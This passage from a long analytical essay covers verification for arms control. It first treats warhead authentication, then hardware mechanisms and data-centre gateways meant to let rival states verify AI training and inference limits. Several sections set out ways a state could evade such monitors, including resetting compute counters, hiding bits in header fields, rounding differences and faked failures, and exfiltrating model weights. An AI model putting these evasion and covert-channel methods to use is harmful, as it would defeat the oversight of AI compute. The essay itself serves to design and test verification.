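4. At later inspections, the machine displays the hash again. If A has changed the card, the hash will be different.

The card holds 512 bits. The bin counts take up 288, and another 16 help catch reading errors. A fills the remaining 208 with any pattern it likes. Without that padding, B could guess plausible sets of counts and hash each one until it found a match.

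A punched card also lets A reveal part of the template later. Each count has 24 positions on the card. A can mask everything except the first 11 positions for one bin. If they are all zeros, B learns that the count is below 2¹³, or 8,192, but not its exact value. An electronic template signed as a single file doesn't allow this.

The group tried the comparison 100 times on a 4.5 kg ball of plutonium, and the ball passed every time. This was a more realistic test object than a cobalt source, but the test showed only that a genuine object passes, not that a similar fake would fail. B would still have to trust the machine that reads the card, calculates the hash and lights the lamp.

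### Measuring without learning the secret

Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed a way to keep the secret out of the electronics. Their method is based on the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

INMM's proceedings illustrate the idea with marbles. Party A has two cups and wants to prove to party B that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. If each cup holds 60, A puts 40 marbles in each of two buckets and doesn't let B look inside. B chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100. A would have prepared the buckets to reach that total whatever number the cups held, so the count doesn't reveal the number.

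If A is cheating, one cup might hold 60 and the other 50. A could prepare buckets of 40 and 50 to bring both totals to 100. But if B pairs them the other way round, the totals will be 110 and 90. B has a 50% chance of catching A in each round, and a 97% chance over five rounds.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a grid of detectors filled with gel. The neutrons make tiny bubbles that someone can count later without electronics. Before the test, A secretly loads each detector with bubbles to form a negative of the expected image. B chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. If the objects match, the negative and the new image add up to the same agreed number of bubbles in every detector, so B sees a blank picture.

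Random variation in the total could still reveal the secret. A neutron count typically varies by about its square root. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and the warhead lets through 700 neutrons. If A loaded exactly 300 bubbles every time, the total would vary by about 26, the square root of 700. B could repeat the test, measure that variation and work out the 700. A therefore loads a random number that averages 300 and varies as a real count would. The total then varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever the object is.

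After a successful test, the detectors hold no secret, so B can examine them, which an ordinary information barrier doesn't allow. In computer simulations with 367 detectors, the method could expose large removals or substitutions of material, such as lead in place of tungsten, even when each detector's total was as low as 1,000. The Princeton researchers later tested it on arrangements of metal cubes. According to SpaceWar's *Cryptographic technique that may have applicability to future nuclear disarmament agreements*, this was the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof.

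A group led by Scott Kemp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a different physical effect, the absorption of gamma rays by atomic nuclei at energies that depend on the isotope. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil whose composition only the host knows. The inspector sees the rays that the foil gives off, which depend on both the warhead and the foil. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that in simulations based on a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes more than 99.9% of the time. Kemp argued that building a new weapon would be easier than making a fake that passed.

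### Who vouches for the reference warhead?

Both methods can show that objects match, but not that any of them is a warhead. If A presented only identical empty containers, they would all match. A Sandia panel made this objection to the Princeton proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues).

B therefore needs at least one warhead that it already believes is real. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking one from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. But their method requires the reference warhead at every later inspection, and the two states would have to guard it jointly in between. The punched card avoids this because B needs the reference warhead only once.

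The panel's second worry was that a failed test can reveal the secret. If the neutron beam didn't switch on, B would see the preloaded negative of A's warhead. A slightly misplaced object would leave visible edges in the picture, and errors too small to notice could add up over many tests. B would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but that would expose part of the negative. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that B learns the counts but not where they came from, though it wasn't sure that even this would be safe.

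State C faces another problem. A standard zero-knowledge proof convinces B, but B can't use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else, because B could have made it up. Cryptographers often want this property, but arms controllers usually want a record that can convince others.

The panel did like the proposal's rule that the inspector chooses at the last minute which object goes with which instrument, and thought it could be useful in other systems. That choice gives B some control over the test even if A owns everything in the room.

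### Is politics or engineering to blame?

No rival states had jointly accepted a device for confirming warheads by the end of 2026. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that, after about 30 years of work, no system had satisfied both host and inspector. In 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in arms control. New START has since expired without a replacement that would require such a device.

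Shea mostly blames politics for the end of the Trilateral Initiative. The working group's final report found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from verifying the plutonium. By late 2001 the United States and Russia were close to agreeing on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. Mayhew agrees that political will ran out first, but notes that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment, and thinks they could probably have settled this with more time.

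The difference between these judgements and Kütt and Glaser's pessimism partly reflects what each device had to do. The Trilateral Initiative needed to confirm the presence of plutonium, not warheads, and the parties had agreed that an attribute check was enough. Kütt and Glaser wanted a machine that would satisfy a deeply suspicious rival. Negotiators can accept some remaining doubt if an agreement is valuable enough, but nobody has had to decide how much doubt to accept.

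Politics is only part of the explanation. In 2000 the two governments were cooperating closely enough for Russians to watch the measurement of an American weapon component, but the Russians still couldn't authenticate the machine. Better relations would have made them more willing to believe the green lamp without giving them a way to check it.

The lack of a treaty also holds back the engineering. Mayhew describes a trap in which states don't develop verification methods because no agreement is in sight, and then have nothing ready when one becomes possible. But Luke calls research on "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources unless the researchers know what they are measuring and for which agreement. Polack and colleagues hope to get around the problem with ready-made modules, which engineers could test in advance and assemble once negotiators had decided what to measure.

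## How could rival states design and produce one open mechanism for AI chips?

Engineers could start on a checking device for AI chips before any treaty specifies what it must measure. The most detailed plan for one comes from Petrie and colleagues, who wrote it in 2025 for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. They call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It has three parts:

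- A guarantee processor, a small computer on the path between an AI chip and the outside world, examines the data and instructions going in and out.
- A secure enclosure around the chip and the processor reveals tampering or responds to it.
- A set of rules in the processor's software defines what the chip may do, and agreed parties can update it.

The design would be open. States could begin with a limit on training and later add other rules, such as requiring a model to pass a safety test before its training continues. No such device could enforce some rules, such as a ban on searching a program for security flaws in order to exploit them, because the model does the same calculations when its owner means to fix the flaws.

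### A permitted and a forbidden training run

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the computation that goes into a model. Suppose a treaty between states A and B sets the limit at 10²⁶ operations, and every chip in A's data centre can send and receive data only through a guarantee processor. A first trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which the treaty permits.

1. A switches the chips off long enough to clear their memory. When they restart, each guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
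2. A loads the training data. The processors record the size and hash of everything that comes from outside.
3. Each processor counts its chip's operations. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches a log of the operations done by every chip whose work contributed to them.
4. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
5. When A exports the finished model, the processor adds up the log and signs a certificate that the model is under the limit. B sees the certificate but not the total.

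The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice when chips pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only one total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations. Even with a million chips, the full log would be about 30 megabytes, far less than the data that chips normally exchange.

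A then tries to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Halfway through, the count reaches the limit. If the states have set the device only to report, the chips keep running, but A gets no certificate and has to explain to B what the chips were doing. If the states have set it to enforce the limit, the chips stop.

A might try to get round this by exporting the half-trained model, restarting the chips to reset the count to zero, and loading the model again as "training data". To prevent this, the device could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had examined the data and signed its hash. Alternatively, it could accept such data only if A had published the hash at least three months earlier. A could still build a model of 10²⁷ operations in ten stages, but the waiting alone would take more than two years.

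Both remedies have drawbacks. Rival states may not have an auditor they both trust with A's training data. The delay would also prevent A from training an honest model on last week's news.

Step 3 is the hardest to make trustworthy. AI chips already have counters that track their operations, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chipmakers designed these for debugging and that firmware can access them. Petrie and Aarne would rather have the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the answers. They suggest making it powerful enough to recheck one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take trillions of operations a second. A processor that fast could not be the small, old-fashioned chip that inspectors find easiest to check. The random-column test for matrix multiplication would reduce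 the work, and engineers could leave the signing to a separate, simpler chip.

They also have to decide where to put the processor. It would be safest inside the AI chip, but only the chip's designer can put it there. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for outsiders is the network card, which plugs into the server. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's cards with its own. But the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks also exchange data over internal links that bypass the card. A processor on the card would have to read the chips' memory directly, or treat the whole rack as one unit in a single enclosure.

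### Adapt, redesign or combine

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rivals to arrive at a design they trust.

The quickest way for rival states to produce an open mechanism is to adapt an existing design. Makers of commercial security modules planned for weaker attackers than states, rushed the modules to market and tied them closely to the rest of a proprietary chip. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid much of this. But a reviewer of a finished design can't always tell why the engineers made a particular choice, so a deliberate weakness may look like an ordinary decision.

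The states could instead design the device together from the beginning and justify every choice to each other. If the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had been working with a rival, someone would have asked where P and Q came from. Joint design makes it harder to hide a weakness, but not impossible, because engineers often have several good options, and a state that secretly knows how to defeat one can give respectable reasons for choosing it. Joint design is also slow, as the eight-year wait for the AVNG showed.

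If the two sides can't cooperate that closely, each can supply parts that overlap with the other's, so neither has to trust every part. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best if there were two blocs, each with members that trust one another.

A single device could combine these approaches. Aarne and Petrie would adapt existing software and chip logic, which experts can check after the fact, and use joint design only for the enclosure, which is much harder to check. This division seems right because joint design is the slowest approach and the enclosure has the weakest science behind it.

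### Two processors that must agree

In the overlapping design, A and B each build a guarantee processor to the same public specification. Both processors receive the same data, and a comparator lets a report out only if their answers match.

Suppose B's processor contains a hardware Trojan that replaces the last digits of the report with part of A's encryption key when a certain 64-bit number arrives. A's processor receives the same number and produces the ordinary report. The two reports don't match, so the comparator lets neither leave the building. The arrangement also protects B. If A's processor secretly halves the count of operations, B's processor gives the true count and the comparator blocks the false one. A backdoor of this kind works only if both processors contain it, which would require the rivals to conspire.

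If the two processors shared one signing key, a state that extracted it from its own processor could forge reports, so each processor should have its own key and sign after the comparator has approved the text. The states would also need a signature scheme that rules out Simmons's subliminal channel. They would have to release reports at fixed times, or B's processor could send a message by answering slightly early or late.

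Aarne and Petrie expect the extra parts to raise costs "somewhat", for example from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. For 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, the total would rise from $75 million to $150 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that an increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with support from top leaders. If those figures are right, only governments that badly want the agreement would pay for two processors.

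Deciding what to do when the processors disagree is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device could lock down. But B could then stop A's data centre with a much simpler Trojan, one that makes B's processor give a wrong answer when it receives a signal. Accidental errors would also trigger lockdowns. If each processor made one error in 100 years, the 100,000 processors in A's data centre would produce nearly three mismatches a day.

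Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority result, so that one faulty processor can't stop the chip. This works well against accidents, but when two rival states share the design, someone has to supply the third processor, and a state that supplied two could outvote the other.

A would be safer if a mismatch blocked only the report and left the chip running. Experts from both states could then feed the same data to spare processors of each make to find out which one had gone wrong. B would want a limit on missing reports, because A could otherwise cause mismatches on purpose to hide a forbidden run.

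Nothing checks the comparator itself. If A rigs it to pass whatever A's processor produces, B's processor is useless. Nothing checks the circuit that delivers data to both processors either, and if it delivers the same false data to both, even processors that haven't been tampered with will produce the same false answer. Comparing two short reports of 256 bits each takes about 500 logic gates, few enough to build from old parts that inspectors can examine one by one. It would be far harder to build a simple comparator for all the traffic on a fast network link.

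Both sides must also trust the enclosure that protects these shared parts. Aarne and Petrie propose putting an enclosure from one bloc, A, inside or around an enclosure from the other, B. A may know a secret way through its own layer, but it would still have to get through B's. The two layers would have to let out the heat from chips that use up to 1,200 watts, and B's layer might contain a hidden way to destroy the chip.

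### Watching the factory

A joint design protects the states only if the factory builds it. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, an international body, the main states or both would oversee production. Each bloc would keep a representative at every plant, and the plants would have cameras and strict entry controls. The manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so that switching to another would require the body's permission. Staff would be checked for links to intelligence agencies.

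Outside laboratories would test every guarantee processor, and a random draw would assign each processor to a laboratory. Without the draw, a factory working with a corrupt laboratory could send all its bad chips there and be certain to succeed. If one of five laboratories is corrupt and the factory slips in ten bad chips that an honest laboratory would catch, the chance that the draw sends all ten to the corrupt one is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

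Finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and inspectors would take perhaps one in 1,000 for closer study. They would image some of these chips in detail and attack some of the enclosures to check that the tamper response works. Customers would receive devices at random, so nobody could arrange to buy a particular bad batch.

Outside researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break them. Aarne and Petrie want the factory tested the same way, with rewards for authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, that get a bad chip through. An agency might keep its best method for later use, so a run of failed attempts would be only moderately reassuring.

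Aarne and Petrie describe these defences as largely independent and think attackers would find an easier target elsewhere. That is plausible for attackers who try to swap chips or bribe a guard. But the laboratories and the final inspection both depend on someone recognising a bad chip, and a dopant Trojan might go undetected at every stage. The plan therefore works best for a guarantee processor simple enough to image completely.

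### Who may change the rules?

If the device can stop a chip, whoever controls its rules has power over A's data centre. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major powers or blocs, must sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires, so the chips stop unless their owners keep updating them. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them can extend the old one.

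The veto protects A from a rule aimed at it, such as one that slows down a type of chip only A uses. But it also lets the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. Small states might share one veto.

Expiry prevents a state from quietly keeping old rules after everyone else has accepted stricter ones. But on its own it makes the veto more dangerous, because a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign anything and wait for its rivals' chips to stop.

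Extensions remove that threat but open another way to cheat. A could agree to a strict new version in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of its data centres. How many signatures an extension should need depends on which danger is worse. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can stop the chips by refusing to sign | Who can secretly keep old rules in force |
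|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one state |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one state | Only all three together |

If A and B are the only approvers, there is no middle option. Either each can stop the other's chips, or each can secretly extend the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Chips could also report which version they are running, but A might run the old version on some chips and claim to have lost them.

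If chips fell back to a permanent minimum version instead of stopping, that would limit what a state can lose in a dispute. The minimum might always allow small groups of chips to run anything, and larger groups to run models that the approvers had once accepted as safe. A's hospitals and banks could then keep using AI while the governments argued about new training runs. Aarne and Petrie warn that a fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

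Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. A would not have to fear an abusive new rule, but the states couldn't tighten a limit that turned out to be too generous.

Many of these problems disappear if the device only reports. B can't use it to stop A's chips, and A can always refuse to provide a report and accept the consequences. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues concede that their original idea of fully automatic checks on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

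Aarne and Petrie also argue that an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable. In their model, staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each state and losing an AI race is worth nothing. A state gains by cheating first if

*value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins > 1*

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the first cheater's chance of winning is above 74%. If the device only reports, B can respond as soon as it notices, so A's chance may stay near 50%. If the device enforces limits and A has learned to unlock its own chips, A's chance is higher because B's chips are still locked. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a short lead might be enough to tempt A.

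### How far the work has got

Several funders have paid for early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a grant round for projects that would show flexHEGs are feasible. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, listed a treaty between the United States and China as one possible use. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, but it covers only one source of evidence, not the whole device.

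In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI hardware into four grades of feasibility, adapted from the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness. On that scale, level 1 is a bare concept and level 9 is a system in use.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Deployable now (levels 7–9) |
| Locating chips by timed signals, in software | Near-term (levels 4–6) |
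| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research (levels 2–3) |
| Certificates from a flexHEG | Needs research (levels 2–3) |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start | Speculative (level 1) |

Commercial technology has moved faster. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's system for shielding programs from a machine's owner did not yet work across several servers. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among all 72 AI chips in a rack. A flexHEG could use the same encryption, though a treaty would need to appoint another party to vouch for the keys in Nvidia's place.

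The enclosure needs more work. In 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest American rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think that states probably could. The devices also protect small encryption processors rather than AI chips, which run hot. According to a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, existing defences may be inadequate for flexHEG because the attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

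Better sensors are being developed. One design, published in 2026, sends a very short electrical pulse through a mesh on an ordinary circuit board and measures the echoes. A probe or a soldered wire changes the echoes. The parts cost less than €10, and the prototype detected every attack in its tests, including oscilloscope probes and fine soldering.

Once the sensors detect a break-in, the device has to disable the chip before the intruder can stop it. Petrie and Aarne's simplest method is a capacitor that engineers could add to existing hardware to burn out the chip with excess voltage. Thousands of tiny one-time switches inside the chip would also work, but only the chip's designer could put them there.

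### Objections and replies

Many people will think this is too slow. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable. They estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million, and roughly 50 to 90 person-years for its main projects. An essay by a flexHEG author for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million that would aim for a prototype at level 5 or 6, after which industry would take over.

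Deployment would take additional time. Petrie and Aarne think that add-on devices or new firmware could be in use within two to four years if they fit easily into existing machines. If chipmakers have to build the mechanism in, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. If work began in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari adds that delay could also make production harder to oversee, because oversight is practical only while a few companies make all the most advanced chips.

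Petrie and colleagues admit that the critics may be right about the timing, but reply that partial results would still be useful. Even a handful of trusted machines would let two states test an AI model together without either revealing its secrets. Locks, seals and cameras could protect the first data centres while engineers worked on better protection.

A state could also show inspectors its new devices while training a forbidden model on some of the millions of AI chips already installed. Aarne and Petrie propose counting the existing chips from sales records, inspecting large groups of them and fitting devices to as many as possible. They accept that nobody could prove there were no secret data centres.

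Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. This growth helps the states because, if it continued and every new chip had a device, the old chips would make up only about 8% of the total after three years. The old chips could still train a model as large as any that exists today, so a treaty meant to stop such models would need to control those chips directly.

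Chipmakers may object that an open mechanism would expose their trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne reply that a guarantee processor on the data path can treat the AI chip as a black box, so only the processor's own design has to be public. This answers much of the objection, but the processor may still need to read the chip's memory, and existing chips accept only firmware signed by their makers. Nvidia could therefore have to help even if its designs stay secret.

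The most discouraging evidence comes from arms control. American and Russian laboratories spent decades on simpler machines without producing one that both sides accepted for warheads. Petrie and colleagues don't expect a flexHEG to be enough on its own. They would combine it with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary spying, and they think a device that rivals only partly trust can still add some confidence. They also assume that governments would attempt this only after concluding that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Those governments might then tolerate more doubt than the warhead negotiators did.

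The enclosure also doesn't have to be perfect to catch A. Ansari argues that even a state can't afford to open thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory, and that a rigged production run is the greater danger. That should reassure B much more than A, which has to fear even one rigged device. A's surest protection is to keep B's hardware away from A's model altogether.

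## Can verification work if each state trusts only its own hardware?

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a design in which each state brings its own processor, and the wiring lets each state check what the other's processor sends. State B's hardware would still see state A's data, but A could compare everything that hardware sent out with what it should have sent.

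The two states would still share some parts, but these are pieces of glass with no logic in them. The most important is the optical splitter, which turns one signal into two identical copies. It is made by fusing the cores of two optical fibres so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. Nobody can program a splitter, and an inspector can examine one under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either state could have any splitter unplugged without notice and taken to a laboratory. Another passive part, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, so A can watch B's link without sending anything back along it.

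### Following a packet out of the building

Suppose A's data centre runs a chatbot, and every cable to the outside passes through the gateway. A server is sending a customer part of an answer. The data travel in packets. Each packet has a payload, which here is a piece of the answer, and a header, which contains addresses and other delivery information.

1. The packet reaches the gateway before A encrypts it for its journey across the internet.
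2. A device known as an active warden overwrites every part of the header in which A could have hidden a message. It fills the padding with zeros and puts random numbers in place of A's port and sequence numbers. It also keeps a table of these changes so that replies reach the right machine.
3. The warden holds the packet for a few thousandths of a second and releases it on a fixed schedule, so A can't hide a message in the gaps between packets.
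4. B's processor receives the traffic and computes one hash for the payloads of a whole group of packets.
5. The hash sets off towards B on its own fibre. A splitter gives A a copy, and A computes the same hash from its own record of the packets and compares the two.
6. On its way out, the hash passes through a re-timer that A controls. The re-timer turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything B's processor hid in the light or the timing. Another splitter shows B's processor what the re-timer sent, so A can't alter the hash unnoticed.

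Both states store the hash and note when it arrived. A keeps the packets.

A given group of packets has only one correct hash, so B's processor cannot hide a message in it. If the processor also signs the hashes, the states will need a signature scheme that closes Simmons's subliminal channel. A would probably also want its re-timer to hold each hash until the comparison is finished, because otherwise A might discover a leak only after it had happened.

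The design needs a warden because someone outside could otherwise use the port numbers in the header to send data, for example by connecting from port 5000 to send a 0 and from port 5001 to send a 1. At 1,000 connections a second, that would carry about 10 MB a day into the data centre.

B might try to work backwards from the hashes to A's data. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, B could hash all 200,000 in advance and then read every answer by looking up the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence shorter than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

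### Random numbers that neither side chose

The warden could also stop A's hidden messages by always writing the same numbers in the header, but outsiders can hijack a connection if they can predict its sequence numbers. The numbers have to be random, and whoever picked them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have both states generate them, using a coin-flip protocol. To produce a random number of four binary digits:

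1. A secretly picks 1011, and B secretly picks 0110.
2. Each attaches a long random string to its number, hashes the result and sends the other the hash. Neither can now change its number.
3. Each reveals its number and its string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. They compare the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101.

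As long as one side picks at random, the result is random whatever the other side does. Without the hashes, B could wait to see A's number and then choose a reply that gave any result it liked. If A sent 1011, for example, B could reply with 0100 to get 1111. The long strings, like the padding on the punched cards, stop B from finding A's number by hashing all 16 possibilities.

This leaves a small loophole. If B reveals first, A learns the result before B does and could pretend that its own device has failed. The states would have to count and limit such failures.

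The gateway would prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in order, so packets never wait for a coin flip. Both sides know which number comes next and can check the warden's output to confirm it used that number, so it doesn't matter who built the warden.

### Repeating the work in a sealed room

B can't tell from the hashes alone whether A has obeyed the agreement. B has to find out what A's chips were doing when they produced the traffic, and the surest way is to repeat some of the computation. That requires computers that A trusts with its model and its customers' messages, and that B trusts to give correct results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

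Cankaya again proposes that the states use separate computers. A sealed room inside A's data centre would contain at least three small sets of machines, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, which could be state C. The sets would come from different suppliers and run different software, so one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all.

Suppose B picks hash number 40,217 at random and sends the number into the room over a one-way link. A supplies the packets that produced the hash, along with the customer's request, the model and a log of the settings it used. Splitters deliver the same data to all three sets of machines. Each set hashes the packets to confirm that they are the ones B's processor received, then runs the request through the model again and checks that it gives the same answer. Each set also applies the rules the states have agreed on, for example that the model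 must be on an approved list. If the three verdicts match, a short result leaves the room, and A gets a copy.

If A can't produce the packets, or they don't match the hash, A fails the check. If the packets match but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, A may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three sets of machines disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

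If B has no AI chips of its own that it trusts, it can use a small, simple checking device to supervise an accelerator it doesn't trust. The device gives the accelerator A's inputs but not A's claimed answer. Even if A has rigged the accelerator, it can't repeat the claim and has to do the calculation to get the right result.

These checks mainly stop A from getting the results of secret work out of the building. If A trained a forbidden model on these chips and sent it out disguised as chatbot answers, the packets would match their hashes, but rerunning the declared requests would not reproduce them. With enough checks, B can also add up how much chip time the declared work must have taken and see whether much was left for anything else.

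### How many checks, and at what cost

B only has to repeat a little of the work. The sampling formula used for chip inspections applies here too. If A has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

But 0.1% can be a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues work out a deliberately wasteful example with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and 200 bytes of packaging around every token. The data centre sends out about 40 GB a second, or 1,260 million GB a year. 0.1% of that would hold more than 1,000 copies of a 1,000 GB model. For the same 96% chance of catching A smuggling out one copy over the year, B would need about 4 million checks, or 11,000 a day. B could probably manage that, since a fleet of 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests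 a day by Cankaya's estimate. B would need fewer checks if the traffic were more compact, because a stolen model would make up a larger share of it.

A would have to store the year's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They suggest hashing the traffic with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. That makes sabotage harder, because an attacker at the factory doesn't know what circuit the chip will hold. An FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash all the traffic in their example using 13% of its logic.

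### What exists so far

The gateway exists only as a simulation written in Python, which handled about 39 million bits a second. The data centre in the example would need about 8,000 times that speed. Other researchers have built active wardens that keep up with links of 100 billion bits a second, but they assumed one trusted party owned the device. One of the most advanced was a reprogrammed network switch. According to Cankaya, a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into the circuits of an FPGA, and nobody has built one yet.

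Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for the audits.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes related pilots at two companies. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' calculations. The system uses a method called DiFR, which allows for small rounding differences between the original calculation and the repeat. Amodo is also working on hashing packets and on wiping memory in a way that others can verify.

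Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This independence matters because a company testing its own product has little reason to look for an attack that would defeat it. Amodo's account gives no results from either project, so it doesn't yet show that the idea works against a determined state.

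### Why the repeated calculation must match exactly

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A chip may change the order depending on how many requests it is processing at once, and a tiny difference can occasionally change the next word of an answer.

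If B accepts small mismatches, A can use them to hide data. Even with the best published checks, A can hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000 GB model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues say this channel is orders of magnitude larger than all the others left in their design.

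The remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly. Cankaya argues that A only needs to log the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes its model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has also written an early version of a program that imitates the rounding of AI chips on other hardware, though it isn't designed for speed. The engineering problem looks solvable, but until someone solves it at full scale, A could get a model out through the gateway.

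### Work that never has to leave

The gateway doesn't limit messages hidden in incoming data. A's staff elsewhere could hide instructions in ordinary-looking questions to the chatbot and so start a secret job inside the data centre. A warden could reword the questions while keeping their meaning, but customers might then get worse answers.

Some secret jobs would need to send out very little data. A could fake a breakdown partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a code. In an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry about 13 bits, and a fleet of 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 hardware failures a day. At that rate, A could send roughly 1,000 bits a day, or a couple of lines of text. That is enough to report the result of a secret experiment the same day, though sending out a large model would take tens of millions of years.

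Cankaya suggests testing the machines' memory to find hidden work inside the building. B fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it and times the replies. The server can read its own memory in about 100 billionths of a second, but fetching the data from another server takes ten to twenty times as long. Quick, correct replies show that the random data is still there, leaving no room for a hidden model. The test would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the disks. When Cankaya wrote the draft in 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a network probe could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

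A could also bypass the gateway with radio signals or pulses on the power cables. Cankaya thinks filters, shielding and jamming could keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not stop them completely. That may be good enough for the main data centre, but in the sealed room, B's programmable machines handle A's model and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might need only three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely. It is still unclear how to supply the room with power without opening a path for leaks.

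Each state could secretly practise attacks on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably. Although the design removes the need for a shared processor, it therefore still needs a shared building that both states believe is secure, with guards, cameras and inspectors that both accept.

### Training runs are harder to check

The design suits chatbots, which receive requests and send back answers. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data for weeks and may send almost nothing outside the cluster. B would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its internal links. Those links carry so much data that the taps could probably record only random samples. Repeating a stretch of training might also take a cluster as large as A's.

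One commentator on the proposal suggests using newer training methods, in which separate groups of chips work on their own share of the data and exchange results only occasionally. B could then repeat the work of one group. But these methods would also make it easier for A to train a model across several hidden sites, so the states might not want to encourage them.

### When an honest state fails a check

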